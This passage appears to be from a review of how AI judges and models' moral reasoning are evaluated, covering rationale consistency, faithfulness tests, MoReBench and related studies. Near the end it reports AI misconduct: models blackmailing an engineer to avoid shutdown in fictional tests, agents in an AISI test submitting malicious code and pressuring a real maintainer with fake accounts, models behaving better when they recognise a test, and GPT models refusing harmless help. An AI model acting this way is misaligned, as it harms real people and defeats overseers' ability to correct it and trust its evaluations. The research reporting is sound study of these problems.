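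Individual votes avoid that difficulty, because the same clinician rated both answers to the same question. In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons, the chosen answer had a lower mark for harmlessness in 4.0% of cases and an equal or lower mark in 46.0%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the second figure, as a sign that many votes carry no information about safety. The same figures also show that the two answers tied on harmlessness 42% of the time, and that when they differed, clinicians chose the safer one in 93% of cases. Clinicians seldom preferred an answer that they themselves considered more dangerous. (They may have adjusted their marks to fit their choice, which would make the agreement look better than it is.)

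Pairs in which both answers are equally safe or equally harmful matter more for training, because clinicians then choose on other grounds. In this study, preferred answers were systematically longer. Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did, although the two groups of features overlapped a good deal. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to reward length, clarity and completeness too.

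A comparison also cannot record that both answers are bad. If two answers recommend a dangerous dose and one explains it more clearly, the clearer one wins, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats that win like any other. A reward model could reproduce every such vote and still score a harmful answer highly. Developers who need to limit harm have to collect separate ratings of each answer, as the clinicians did here, and report the failure rate next to the preference score.

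## Right choices for the wrong reasons: comparing rationales

Many annotators explain their choices in a written rationale, and some judges and reward models now write one before giving a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these rationales to check whether a model that makes the same choices as people also gives the same reasons. Its score, rationale consistency, is the share of the human reasons that also appear in the model's rationale.

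Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons, and their experiments do not test for intent to deceive. In most AI safety research, the term refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later.

### From written comments to a score

The scoring system, MetaJudge, starts from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts compared pairs of answers and wrote comments. The researchers took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split the comments into single points, each about a specific fault in one of the answers, and dropped vague remarks, repetitions and points on which the annotators contradicted one another. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

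The model under test reads the question and both answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. Another language model, the evaluator, compares this list with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that names the same fault with the same evidence gets 1, and one that only calls an answer "illogical" gets 0. Each of the model's reasons can match at most one human point, so a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" cannot count three times. If S_k is the highest total that such a matching can reach on comparison k, and H_k is the number of human points, then over N comparisons

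rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ S_k / H_k

In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a "count limit" of 100 and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. But o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels for each version and a heading that describes the ads as "Under 100 Characters". None of these reasons matches the experts' four points, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. The reasons o3 gave included the length of A's ads, the missing product name and B's missing "in advance", so it scored 3 out of 4.

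Both models get full marks for accuracy, but their reasons predict different behaviour in other cases. B's heading happened to be true, but a judge that relies on headings would also accept it above ads of 150 characters.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Across 19 recent models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency. o3-mini's consistency score was almost 50% lower than o3's. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but scored much lower on consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency.

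It is hard to tell how bad 0.4 is, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of one expert's points a second expert would list. In their published examples, the human list pools comments from three annotators. If three people each named two faults, with no overlap, each would recover only a third of the pooled list. The limit of five reasons also lowers the maximum score, to 5/7 (about 0.71) when the human list has seven points.

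The score was stable in two checks. Replacing the evaluator, a Qwen model, with DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983). When models were tested on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, their ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, both evaluators are language models, so their agreement does not show that people would have matched the points in the same way.

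### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to act as judges. In the usual method, a judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. They multiplied this by a reward for reasons, so that a wrong verdict earns nothing and a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing either. The reward for reasons is average precision:

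AP = (1/H) Σ (matches among the first k reasons) / k

where H is the number of human points and the sum covers only those positions k at which the model's reason matches one. Suppose there are four human points and the judge matches three of them. If the matches are its first three reasons, AP is 3/4 = 0.75. If they are its first, third and fifth, AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4, or 0.57. The judge therefore earns more by putting the reasons that people gave at the top.

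| | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| RM-Bench accuracy, larger model | | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, larger model | | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, suggest that training on reasons taught the judges something useful beyond imitating the annotators' comments. Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share was below 0.1%.

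Accuracy on pairs poorly predicts how well a reward model trains a chatbot, so the researchers also trained a chatbot with each judge. On the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the judge trained on reasons produced the better chatbot for creative writing (69.1% against 62.0%). Its lead on hard prompts was small (21.2% against 19.1%), and the confidence intervals overlap.

The improvement in the reasons carried over less well. Rationale consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 0.01 on creative writing. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning which faults its annotators tend to mention. On creative writing, the combined reward helped mainly by avoiding the decline to 0.17.

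### Human reasons as a target

Rationale consistency is also an agreement score, but its target is people's reasons instead of their choices. That target may be wrong or incomplete, as it may be for any score that marks moral reasoning against a rubric. In the advertisement example, the user did not specify whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags count. A judge that read the limit as 100 words would have had a defensible reason to leave out the point about length, but would have lost a quarter of the marks.

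A model may also have a good reason that is missing from the human list. In another comparison, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and answer A suggested that the user was thinking of Geoffrey Howe. One of GPT-5's objections was that A overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. A human annotator had pointed out that the first name should be Douglas, but the splitting step discarded the remark as extraneous. This did not lower GPT-5's score, because it had enough other reasons to match all three human points. If there had been five human points, the extra reason would have taken the place of one that could score.

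The evaluation does not penalise false reasons unless they take up places that matching reasons could have filled. A judge that gives three matching reasons and two invented ones scores the same as a judge that gives the same three and two sensible reasons that don't match. The training reward is only slightly stricter, since it penalises an invented reason only when a match comes later in the list. High accuracy with low rationale consistency is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a judge, but not proof that its reasons are bad.

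### Whether the stated reasons produced the choice

Even if a judge recovers every human point and adds nothing false, its verdict may have come from something else. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to guide the decision. Rationale consistency does not test faithfulness, because it only compares the judge's written reasons with human ones. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, its verdicts became inconsistent with the reasons it had just written. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons people would give without using them to decide.

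Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a cue that should not affect its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two answers and give a short justification. They attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the recent date than when it had the old one, but its justifications never mentioned the dates.

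On factual questions, two of the six models mentioned the dates more often, Qwen3-235B in 57% of its justifications and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, though their verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's. On creative writing, these figures fell to 5% and 0%, while the shifts stayed near 30 points. All six models are now old. A request for a concise justification leaves little room for minor factors, but that doesn't explain omitting a label that moves verdicts by 30 points. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question may be sensible, but readers can't tell that the judge did so if its justification doesn't mention the date.

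Reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same two summaries with correct labels of origin, swapped labels, a meaningless badge or no label. Both the rankings and the explanations moved towards the labels. They also measured how far the explanation drifted in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged. An agreement rate would miss this drift. The researchers reduced these effects by making the judge first write notes on each summary, with quoted evidence, and then base its scores and ranking on those notes, which it could not edit.

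Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are somewhat more faithful than other models but still acknowledge relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time, according to the review of earlier research in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *RFEval* (2026) tests the working directly by inserting an argument for a different conclusion and checking whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. If neither does, the working probably had little influence on the answer. The benchmark also requires the answer to be consistent with the steps, since a model might give an answer that its own argument doesn't support.

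Researchers know what to look for when they plant a cue, but ordinary mistakes have unknown causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies such mistakes by changing the suspected cause and running the model again. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the results of a small program in 26 of 30 responses. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. This showed that the names had caused the mistake, regardless of how the model might have explained it.

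Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, have privileged access to information about their own choices. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. The other model predicted just as well. For these two models, a self-report therefore deserves no more trust than a well-informed observer's guess, though larger models might differ.

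The same kind of experiment would work for the advertisements. If o3 rejected A partly for its length, shortening the ads should make A more attractive. But o3 might still choose B, because A would still lack the product's name. A better test would correct every fault in A except its length, and then shorten the ads. If o3 preferred B before the ads were shortened and A afterwards, length would have made the difference.

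### Treatment plans for infertility

A doctor who has to approve a plan needs reasons they can check. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared training methods on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. They first trained a medical model to imitate the doctors' recorded decisions, together with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted. They then trained it further with a reward for matching the recorded infertility type, treatment method, drug regimen and starting dose, regardless of its reasoning.

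The further training raised average accuracy on the first three of these from 76.69% to 77.14%. Across the 821 test cases, this was a net gain of 11 correct decisions out of 2,463. The model chose the recorded treatment method in 22 more cases and the recorded drug regimen in 11 fewer. Even the gain on treatment method was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .118).

Two specialists then rated both versions' plans for 100 patients from 1 to 5, without knowing which version had produced them. The first version scored slightly higher for reasoning, 4.17 against 4.08, and for the feasibility of its treatment plan, 4.21 against 4.09. The corrected p-values were .07 and .06, so these differences are suggestive at most. In direct comparisons, the specialists preferred the first version's response 66% of the time. This preference was significant, but it came mainly from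 one specialist, who chose the first version 77.5% of the time, while the other specialist chose it 54% of the time.

The two specialists gave the same rating only 41% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.05, and even AC1 was only 0.32. The "alignment paradox" of the title is also less clear because the specialists found unsupported statements in 15% of the later version's responses and 18.5% of the earlier version's, so the extra training may have reduced them. Liu and colleagues describe the expert review as exploratory.

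Still, the specialists' feasibility ratings hardly depended on whether the model had matched the recorded dose, regimen or treatment method. For the first version, plans with exactly the recorded dose averaged 4.23 and the others 4.19. Either the specialists were judging the coherence of the whole plan, as the researchers believe, or the ratings were too noisy to show a relation. In both cases, a hospital could not have predicted its doctors' ratings from accuracy on these fields alone.

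### Items on which two rules disagree

Rationales are difficult to score and may not be faithful, but choices can show which rule a model follows if the test includes cases where the rules give different answers. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, in which a model decides whether the conclusion follows in each of 200 short arguments. The researchers labelled every argument twice, once by common judgement and once by formal logic.

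| Argument | Common judgement | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Rain makes the ground wet, and it is raining, so the ground is wet. | Follows | Follows |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie. | Does not follow | Follows |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | Follows | Does not follow |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold. | Does not follow | Does not follow |

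In standard logic, "you must tell the truth or lie" is satisfied by telling the truth, so it follows from the stronger duty. "You may have cake or fruit" requires only that at least one of the two is allowed, so permission for cake does not follow. The researchers call arguments on which the labels differ gap items, and 120 of the 200 are of this kind. On these items they calculate

formalist bias = (share matching formal logic) − (share matching common judgement)

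OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with common judgement on all 80 ordinary items but on only 8.9% of the gap items. It matched formal logic on 83.9% of the gap items, giving a bias of 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step, agreed with common judgement on 90% of the ordinary items and 70% of the gap items.

The overall agreement rate therefore depends on the share of gap items in the test. If 5% of the items were gap items, gpt-oss-120b would agree with common judgement on about 95% of the test and Llama on 89%. If half were gap items, the figures would be 54% and 80%. The two rates would be equal with about 14% gap items. A researcher who sampled everyday arguments without considering the share of gap items could easily rank the models in the wrong order for a user who wants ordinary judgement.

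These results do not show that gpt-oss-120b reasons badly. Under the basic prompt, the model had to judge only whether one statement follows from another, a question a logician would answer formally. When it was instead asked what people would naturally infer, its agreement with common judgement on the gap items rose to 49%. The labels for common judgement come from the research literature and from annotators trained in logic, and the researchers have not yet checked them against ordinary people's answers.

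Ozeki and colleagues also tried to identify the models' style of reasoning from their written explanations. Two annotators classified 34 explanations from each of two Qwen models as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. They barely agreed on which standard an explanation used (kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other), whereas the models' answers to gap items showed a clear preference.

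This approach works for any two rules that usually lead to the same choice. The triage nurse puts the sicker patient first and the model always picks the older one, so they differ only when the younger patient is sicker. If that happened in 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about two that distinguish the rules. A researcher can instead write 50 such pairs, on which the age rule would score 0% and the nurse's rule 100%. The padded lists that Zheng and colleagues gave to model judges work the same way, as do the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

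Such items can also show whether a model has copied the target's mistakes. Suppose the nurse tends to underrate patients who do not complain. The nurse and the triage protocol will often disagree on pairs in which the quieter patient is sicker, and high agreement with the nurse on those pairs suggests that the model has copied the nurse's bias. The right answers for these pairs have to come from another source, perhaps how the patients later fared.

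The main difficulty is thinking of the rival rule, which a researcher has to do before writing items to test it. Even unfaithful rationales help, because researchers can get ideas from them about what to try. After reading o3-mini's reasons, for instance, a researcher might put the heading "Under 100 Characters" above ads that are far too long and see whether the model still prefers them.

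## Moral verdicts: matching human judgements and moral competence

Most moral tests for language models use people's judgements as the target, because researchers have no outcomes to check moral judgements against. They can check a nurse's triage decisions against what later happened to the patients, but not a judgement about whether a woman may lie to her dying father about his debts. Models reached high scores on these tests early. Researchers still disagree about whether a high score shows that a model understands morality, and about whether such understanding matters if the model acts well.

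### ETHICS and Delphi

Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020. Paid crowd-workers wrote and labelled most of its more than 130,000 examples. A typical item describes an act in a sentence or two, and the model has to decide whether the act is clearly wrong. The researchers dropped items the workers disagreed on and filtered the rest to make the labels harder to guess from individual words. The score is mostly accuracy against the workers' labels, but in some parts of the dataset a model gets credit only if it labels a whole group of related sentences correctly. A model that labels 90% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, would get credit for only 66% (0.9⁴) of groups of four.

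In 2021, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of this kind. A user describes any act, and Delphi returns a short verdict. Its target is again what ordinary people think, so a high score shows that it can predict common opinion.

A high score of this kind guarantees little about a model's moral competence. As Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Discerning What Matters*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) found that language models scored above the human level on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. They could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. A model can score well despite these reversals because a dataset usually contains only one wording of each case. A model can also beat the human level just by predicting the majority's label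 better than another individual would, as the best model judges do.

Kilov and colleagues compare this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Models' verdicts can also depend on details with no moral content. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that subtle changes to the labels of the answer options altered models' apparent preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models in that study are old, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

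### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities turned these worries into a general argument in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it on particular occasions.

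Performance is poor evidence of competence because a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The risk is high for familiar dilemmas, since the training data probably include the published test questions and expert commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to the models and designed to defeat guesses about the expected answer. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at a co-author's university, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relies on surface patterns might condemn this as incest, even though the case does not require anyone to have had sex with a relative.

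Moral cases also have many dimensions, and a competent model responds only to the relevant ones. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he was on Monday evening. Changing Monday to Tuesday should not affect the verdict, but adding that he was arranging her surprise party should. A test containing only the original case gives the same score to a model that condemns all lies and to one whose verdict depends on the reason for the lie. Haas and colleagues propose systematically varying both kinds of detail, as well as the format of the question. In one earlier study they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

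The last difficulty they raise is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of right answers will not suit every user. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of one stable standpoint. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and they suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

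Later evidence counts against an extreme version of the facsimile worry. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers challenged individual steps in models' moral arguments. The models generally qualified their positions without switching sides, whereas arguments made only of borrowed phrases should have collapsed. However, the same models failed separate tests of whether their verdicts were coherent with one another, so a model can evidently defend a verdict it has just given without giving compatible verdicts elsewhere.

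*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking structural conditions like these before comparing a model with any human target. These checks don't require deciding whose morality is right, but they cannot replace a target, because a model that consistently favoured the rich over the poor would pass a test of coherence.

### A survey of 69 evaluations

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published between 2020 and mid-2025. Its counts show that the field relied heavily on the design of ETHICS.

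| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Scored verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Checked consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether a prompt could shift the model's moral outlook | 13 |
| Checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Tested whether the model recognised that it needed more information | 3 |
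| Supplied raw information instead of a prepared case | 1 |
| Tested whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to the prepared cases. Someone who writes a dilemma in a few sentences has already decided which facts matter and left out almost everything else. The researchers estimate that this completes 99% of the task for the model. They call the ability to pick out the relevant facts moral sensitivity, and prepared cases don't test it.

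They also argue that evaluators should stop looking for moral ground truth, except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, and combining their judgements into one target can produce nonsense. Suppose three raters consider whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence by going to the police. Two think the patient is a serious danger to someone, and two think a serious danger would justify telling the police. Only one rater holds both beliefs, so only one concludes that the doctor may tell them. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would give inconsistent answers: the patient is a serious danger, a serious danger justifies telling the police, and the doctor may not tell them.

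Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This is a more plausible standard than a single right answer, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, so a score for staying within that range is still an agreement score, though one that accepts more verdicts.

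### MoReBench: scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores moral reasoning instead of verdicts. In 59% of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person asks for advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI system has to decide something itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, with at least 20 for each case, and a second specialist reviewed every list.

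Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each one. As the researchers describe it, the score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) / (weight of all criteria)

where all weights count as positive and a response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. Suppose a case has four criteria with weights of +3, +2, +1 and −2. A response that meets the first and third and avoids the fault scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 2)/8 = 75. A blank page would score 25, because it avoids the fault too. In the full dataset, negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight, so a blank page would score about 10.

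This design handles disagreement better than a list of right answers does, because a model can recommend either course of action and still score well, provided it considers what matters. To check this, the researchers had philosophers write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, with one group arguing for each conclusion. The two groups' analyses scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. As with rationale consistency, however, the target is a list of human reasons, which may be incomplete.

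The main results come from the working that reasoning models write before they answer. The table gives the percentage of criteria satisfied.

| | Identifying what matters | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
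| Qwen3 235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding harm and poor at weighing considerations against one another. Harmlessness is easier to achieve than logical reasoning, because a response can often be harmless by leaving something out, but it must contain an argument to count as logical. Larger models did not reliably outscore smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that small models write out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. Scores were almost uncorrelated with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

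The low scores for Gemini probably have a similar cause. Companies with closed models tend to publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, which leave out considerations that the full text may have contained. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored the final responses of 13 models against the same kind of rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 75.1.

### How hard the rubrics are

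Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench greatly underrates models. Their main objection is that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote an analysis. No single analysis includes every relevant point. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' instructions, asked them to write the list instead, and measured how much of the human list the model's list contained.

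| | Score of the model's own analysis | Share of human criteria in the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Some required one particular line of argument, and others combined several demands. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The tested models' average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their responses had not changed.

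This is good evidence that a score of 70 on MoReBench does not mean that a model has missed 30% of what matters. The philosophers' own best analyses, which scored 0.53 and 0.55, also support this. If those scores are on the same scale as the models', the philosophers did worse than all 13 models, though on only 30 cases and with a limit of about 500 words.

It is harder to conclude from these results that models reason well about morality. Llama 3.2 3B is a tiny model by current standards, yet its list recovered 81% of the human criteria. Either almost any language model knows what matters in a moral case, or a list of general points is enough to pass. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.9, so the easier criteria do not separate a small model from a much more capable one. We would also expect a good facsimile of moral competence to produce a list of considerations.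 Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, or whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested moral sensitivity in two experiments. In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published dilemmas by listing the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs without knowing who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, where by the Bradley-Terry formula it would win about 58% of direct comparisons with the human response.

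The second experiment used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words such as "steal". Three of the six models now did worse than the human respondents at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would win about 41% of comparisons with human respondents. Professional philosophers did no better than other people.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that prepared cases inflate models' scores. But their experiments cannot separate the effect of the irrelevant details from other differences. The second set of cases was also new to the models and had different human respondents and judges. The human response used for each case was the best of several, while each model was judged on its first response. Each experiment had 12 cases, so a few unusual ones could also affect the result.

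A larger study by members of the same group reached the opposite conclusion. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes a test with 1,000 generated cases, each presented both on its own and with distracting material, such as an unrelated chat. Models picked out largely the same features in both versions, although the distractions badly confused a model with half a billion parameters. This comparison is cleaner because only the distracting material changes. However, the written cases still contain something moral and the instructions ask the model to look for it, whereas a model working through a company's emails gets no such instruction.

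A model might identify the same relevant features with and without a distraction, yet reach different verdicts. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's group took some of its distractors from that study.

### Whether reliable conduct is enough

People who care mainly about safety may find the search for competence unnecessary. If a model acts rightly in every kind of case, including cases designed to trip it up, a hospital or a bank arguably needs nothing more from it. They trust employees on similar evidence, without inspecting their brains. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) defends a version of this view. It proposes ten functional criteria for artificial moral agents, including sensitivity to context, because older criteria assumed that people could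 inspect how a system works, which they cannot do with language models.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both want good conduct. Haas and colleagues value competence partly because they consider it "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and they doubt that a list of correct verdicts can predict that performance.

Statistics support that doubt. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 perfect answers, the error rate could still be 0.3%, which means 3,000 of a million daily decisions could be wrong. This limit holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the situations the model will face in use. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, will meet situations that no test writer has imagined. So the reply is right that reliable conduct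 would be enough, but a test can establish reliability only if good results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

One reason to expect limited transfer is that models' preferences are not always consistent. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of a statement that get steadily better or worse in one respect. An invented example is a charity that saves 1, 5 or 20 lives. The models ranked the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. They then had to choose between each version and various unrelated statements. A better version should be chosen at least as often as a worse one, but even the best models met this standard only 70% to 80% of the time. The models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training, but Lazar's group has not yet tested whether that training is the reason.

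### Training on the test and training on advice

Earlier research at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, studied transfer by training older Claude models on different kinds of material and measuring how often the models still misbehaved.

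Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model did not face the dilemmas itself in the training examples. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why.

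Direct training often fails to transfer, which is a serious problem for verdict scores because two models could have the same score when one has improved in its general behaviour and the other was only trained on similar cases. Developers who train on a benchmark, or on similar material, can no longer use that benchmark to predict behaviour elsewhere. They need tests that differ from the training material in more than wording.

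The success of training on advice gives the opposing side some support. Philosophers often point out that a person can know what is right and not do it. Lazar calls the ability to know what is right analytical competence and the ability to do it practical competence. If training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas changes what it does in its own, the two abilities are at least connected. But the evidence comes from older models and fictional dilemmas, and an improvement from training does not show that models which already give good advice also act on it.

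### When verdicts and conduct differ

A test that contains only one kind of case can miss some failures of conduct. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, where helping would harm nobody. They added control cases in which a refusal was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, while Grok, from xAI, seldom refused in any. The GPT models would have looked excellent if they had been tested only on the control cases. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds of case noticeably better.

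A more serious example occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was running a routine test of hacking ability, for which it had deliberately allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

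AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results in October. The attack rate did not fall when the prompt stated that the target was a real, unrelated person. But when AISI asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance of the harm therefore cannot explain most of the attacks. The separate question draws attention to the harm, while an agent in the middle of a task is pursuing a goal and is not being asked about ethics. The model may have failed to apply what it knew, or it may have put the goal first.

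The attack rate comes from one model, tested with safeguards off and assigned to break into systems, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the test does show that a model's verdict on an act can be a poor predictor of whether it commits that act. Asking a wider variety of moral questions would not have solved this problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also identified the situation as a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes its situation is real.

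Researchers can measure the gap between a model's verdicts and its actions by recording both in every scenario. Suppose a model calls an attack harmful in 90 of 100 scenarios and carries it out in 40. The model would score 90% on a verdict test, but in at least 30 scenarios it carried out an attack that it called harmful.

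## Opinion surveys and clinical dilemmas: targets that disagree among themselves

Suppose 55% of physicians would recommend a risky operation to a patient and 45% would advise against it. A model that always recommends the operation agrees with a randomly chosen physician 55% of the time. A model that recommends it in 55% of its answers agrees only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, but it has better distributional agreement, which is the match between a model's spread of answers and the spread in a group of people. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. With two possible answers, it equals the difference in the share that recommends the operation.

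| How the model answers | Agreement with a random physician | Agreement with the majority | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the operation | 55% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Recommends it 55% of the time | 50.5% | 55% | 0 |
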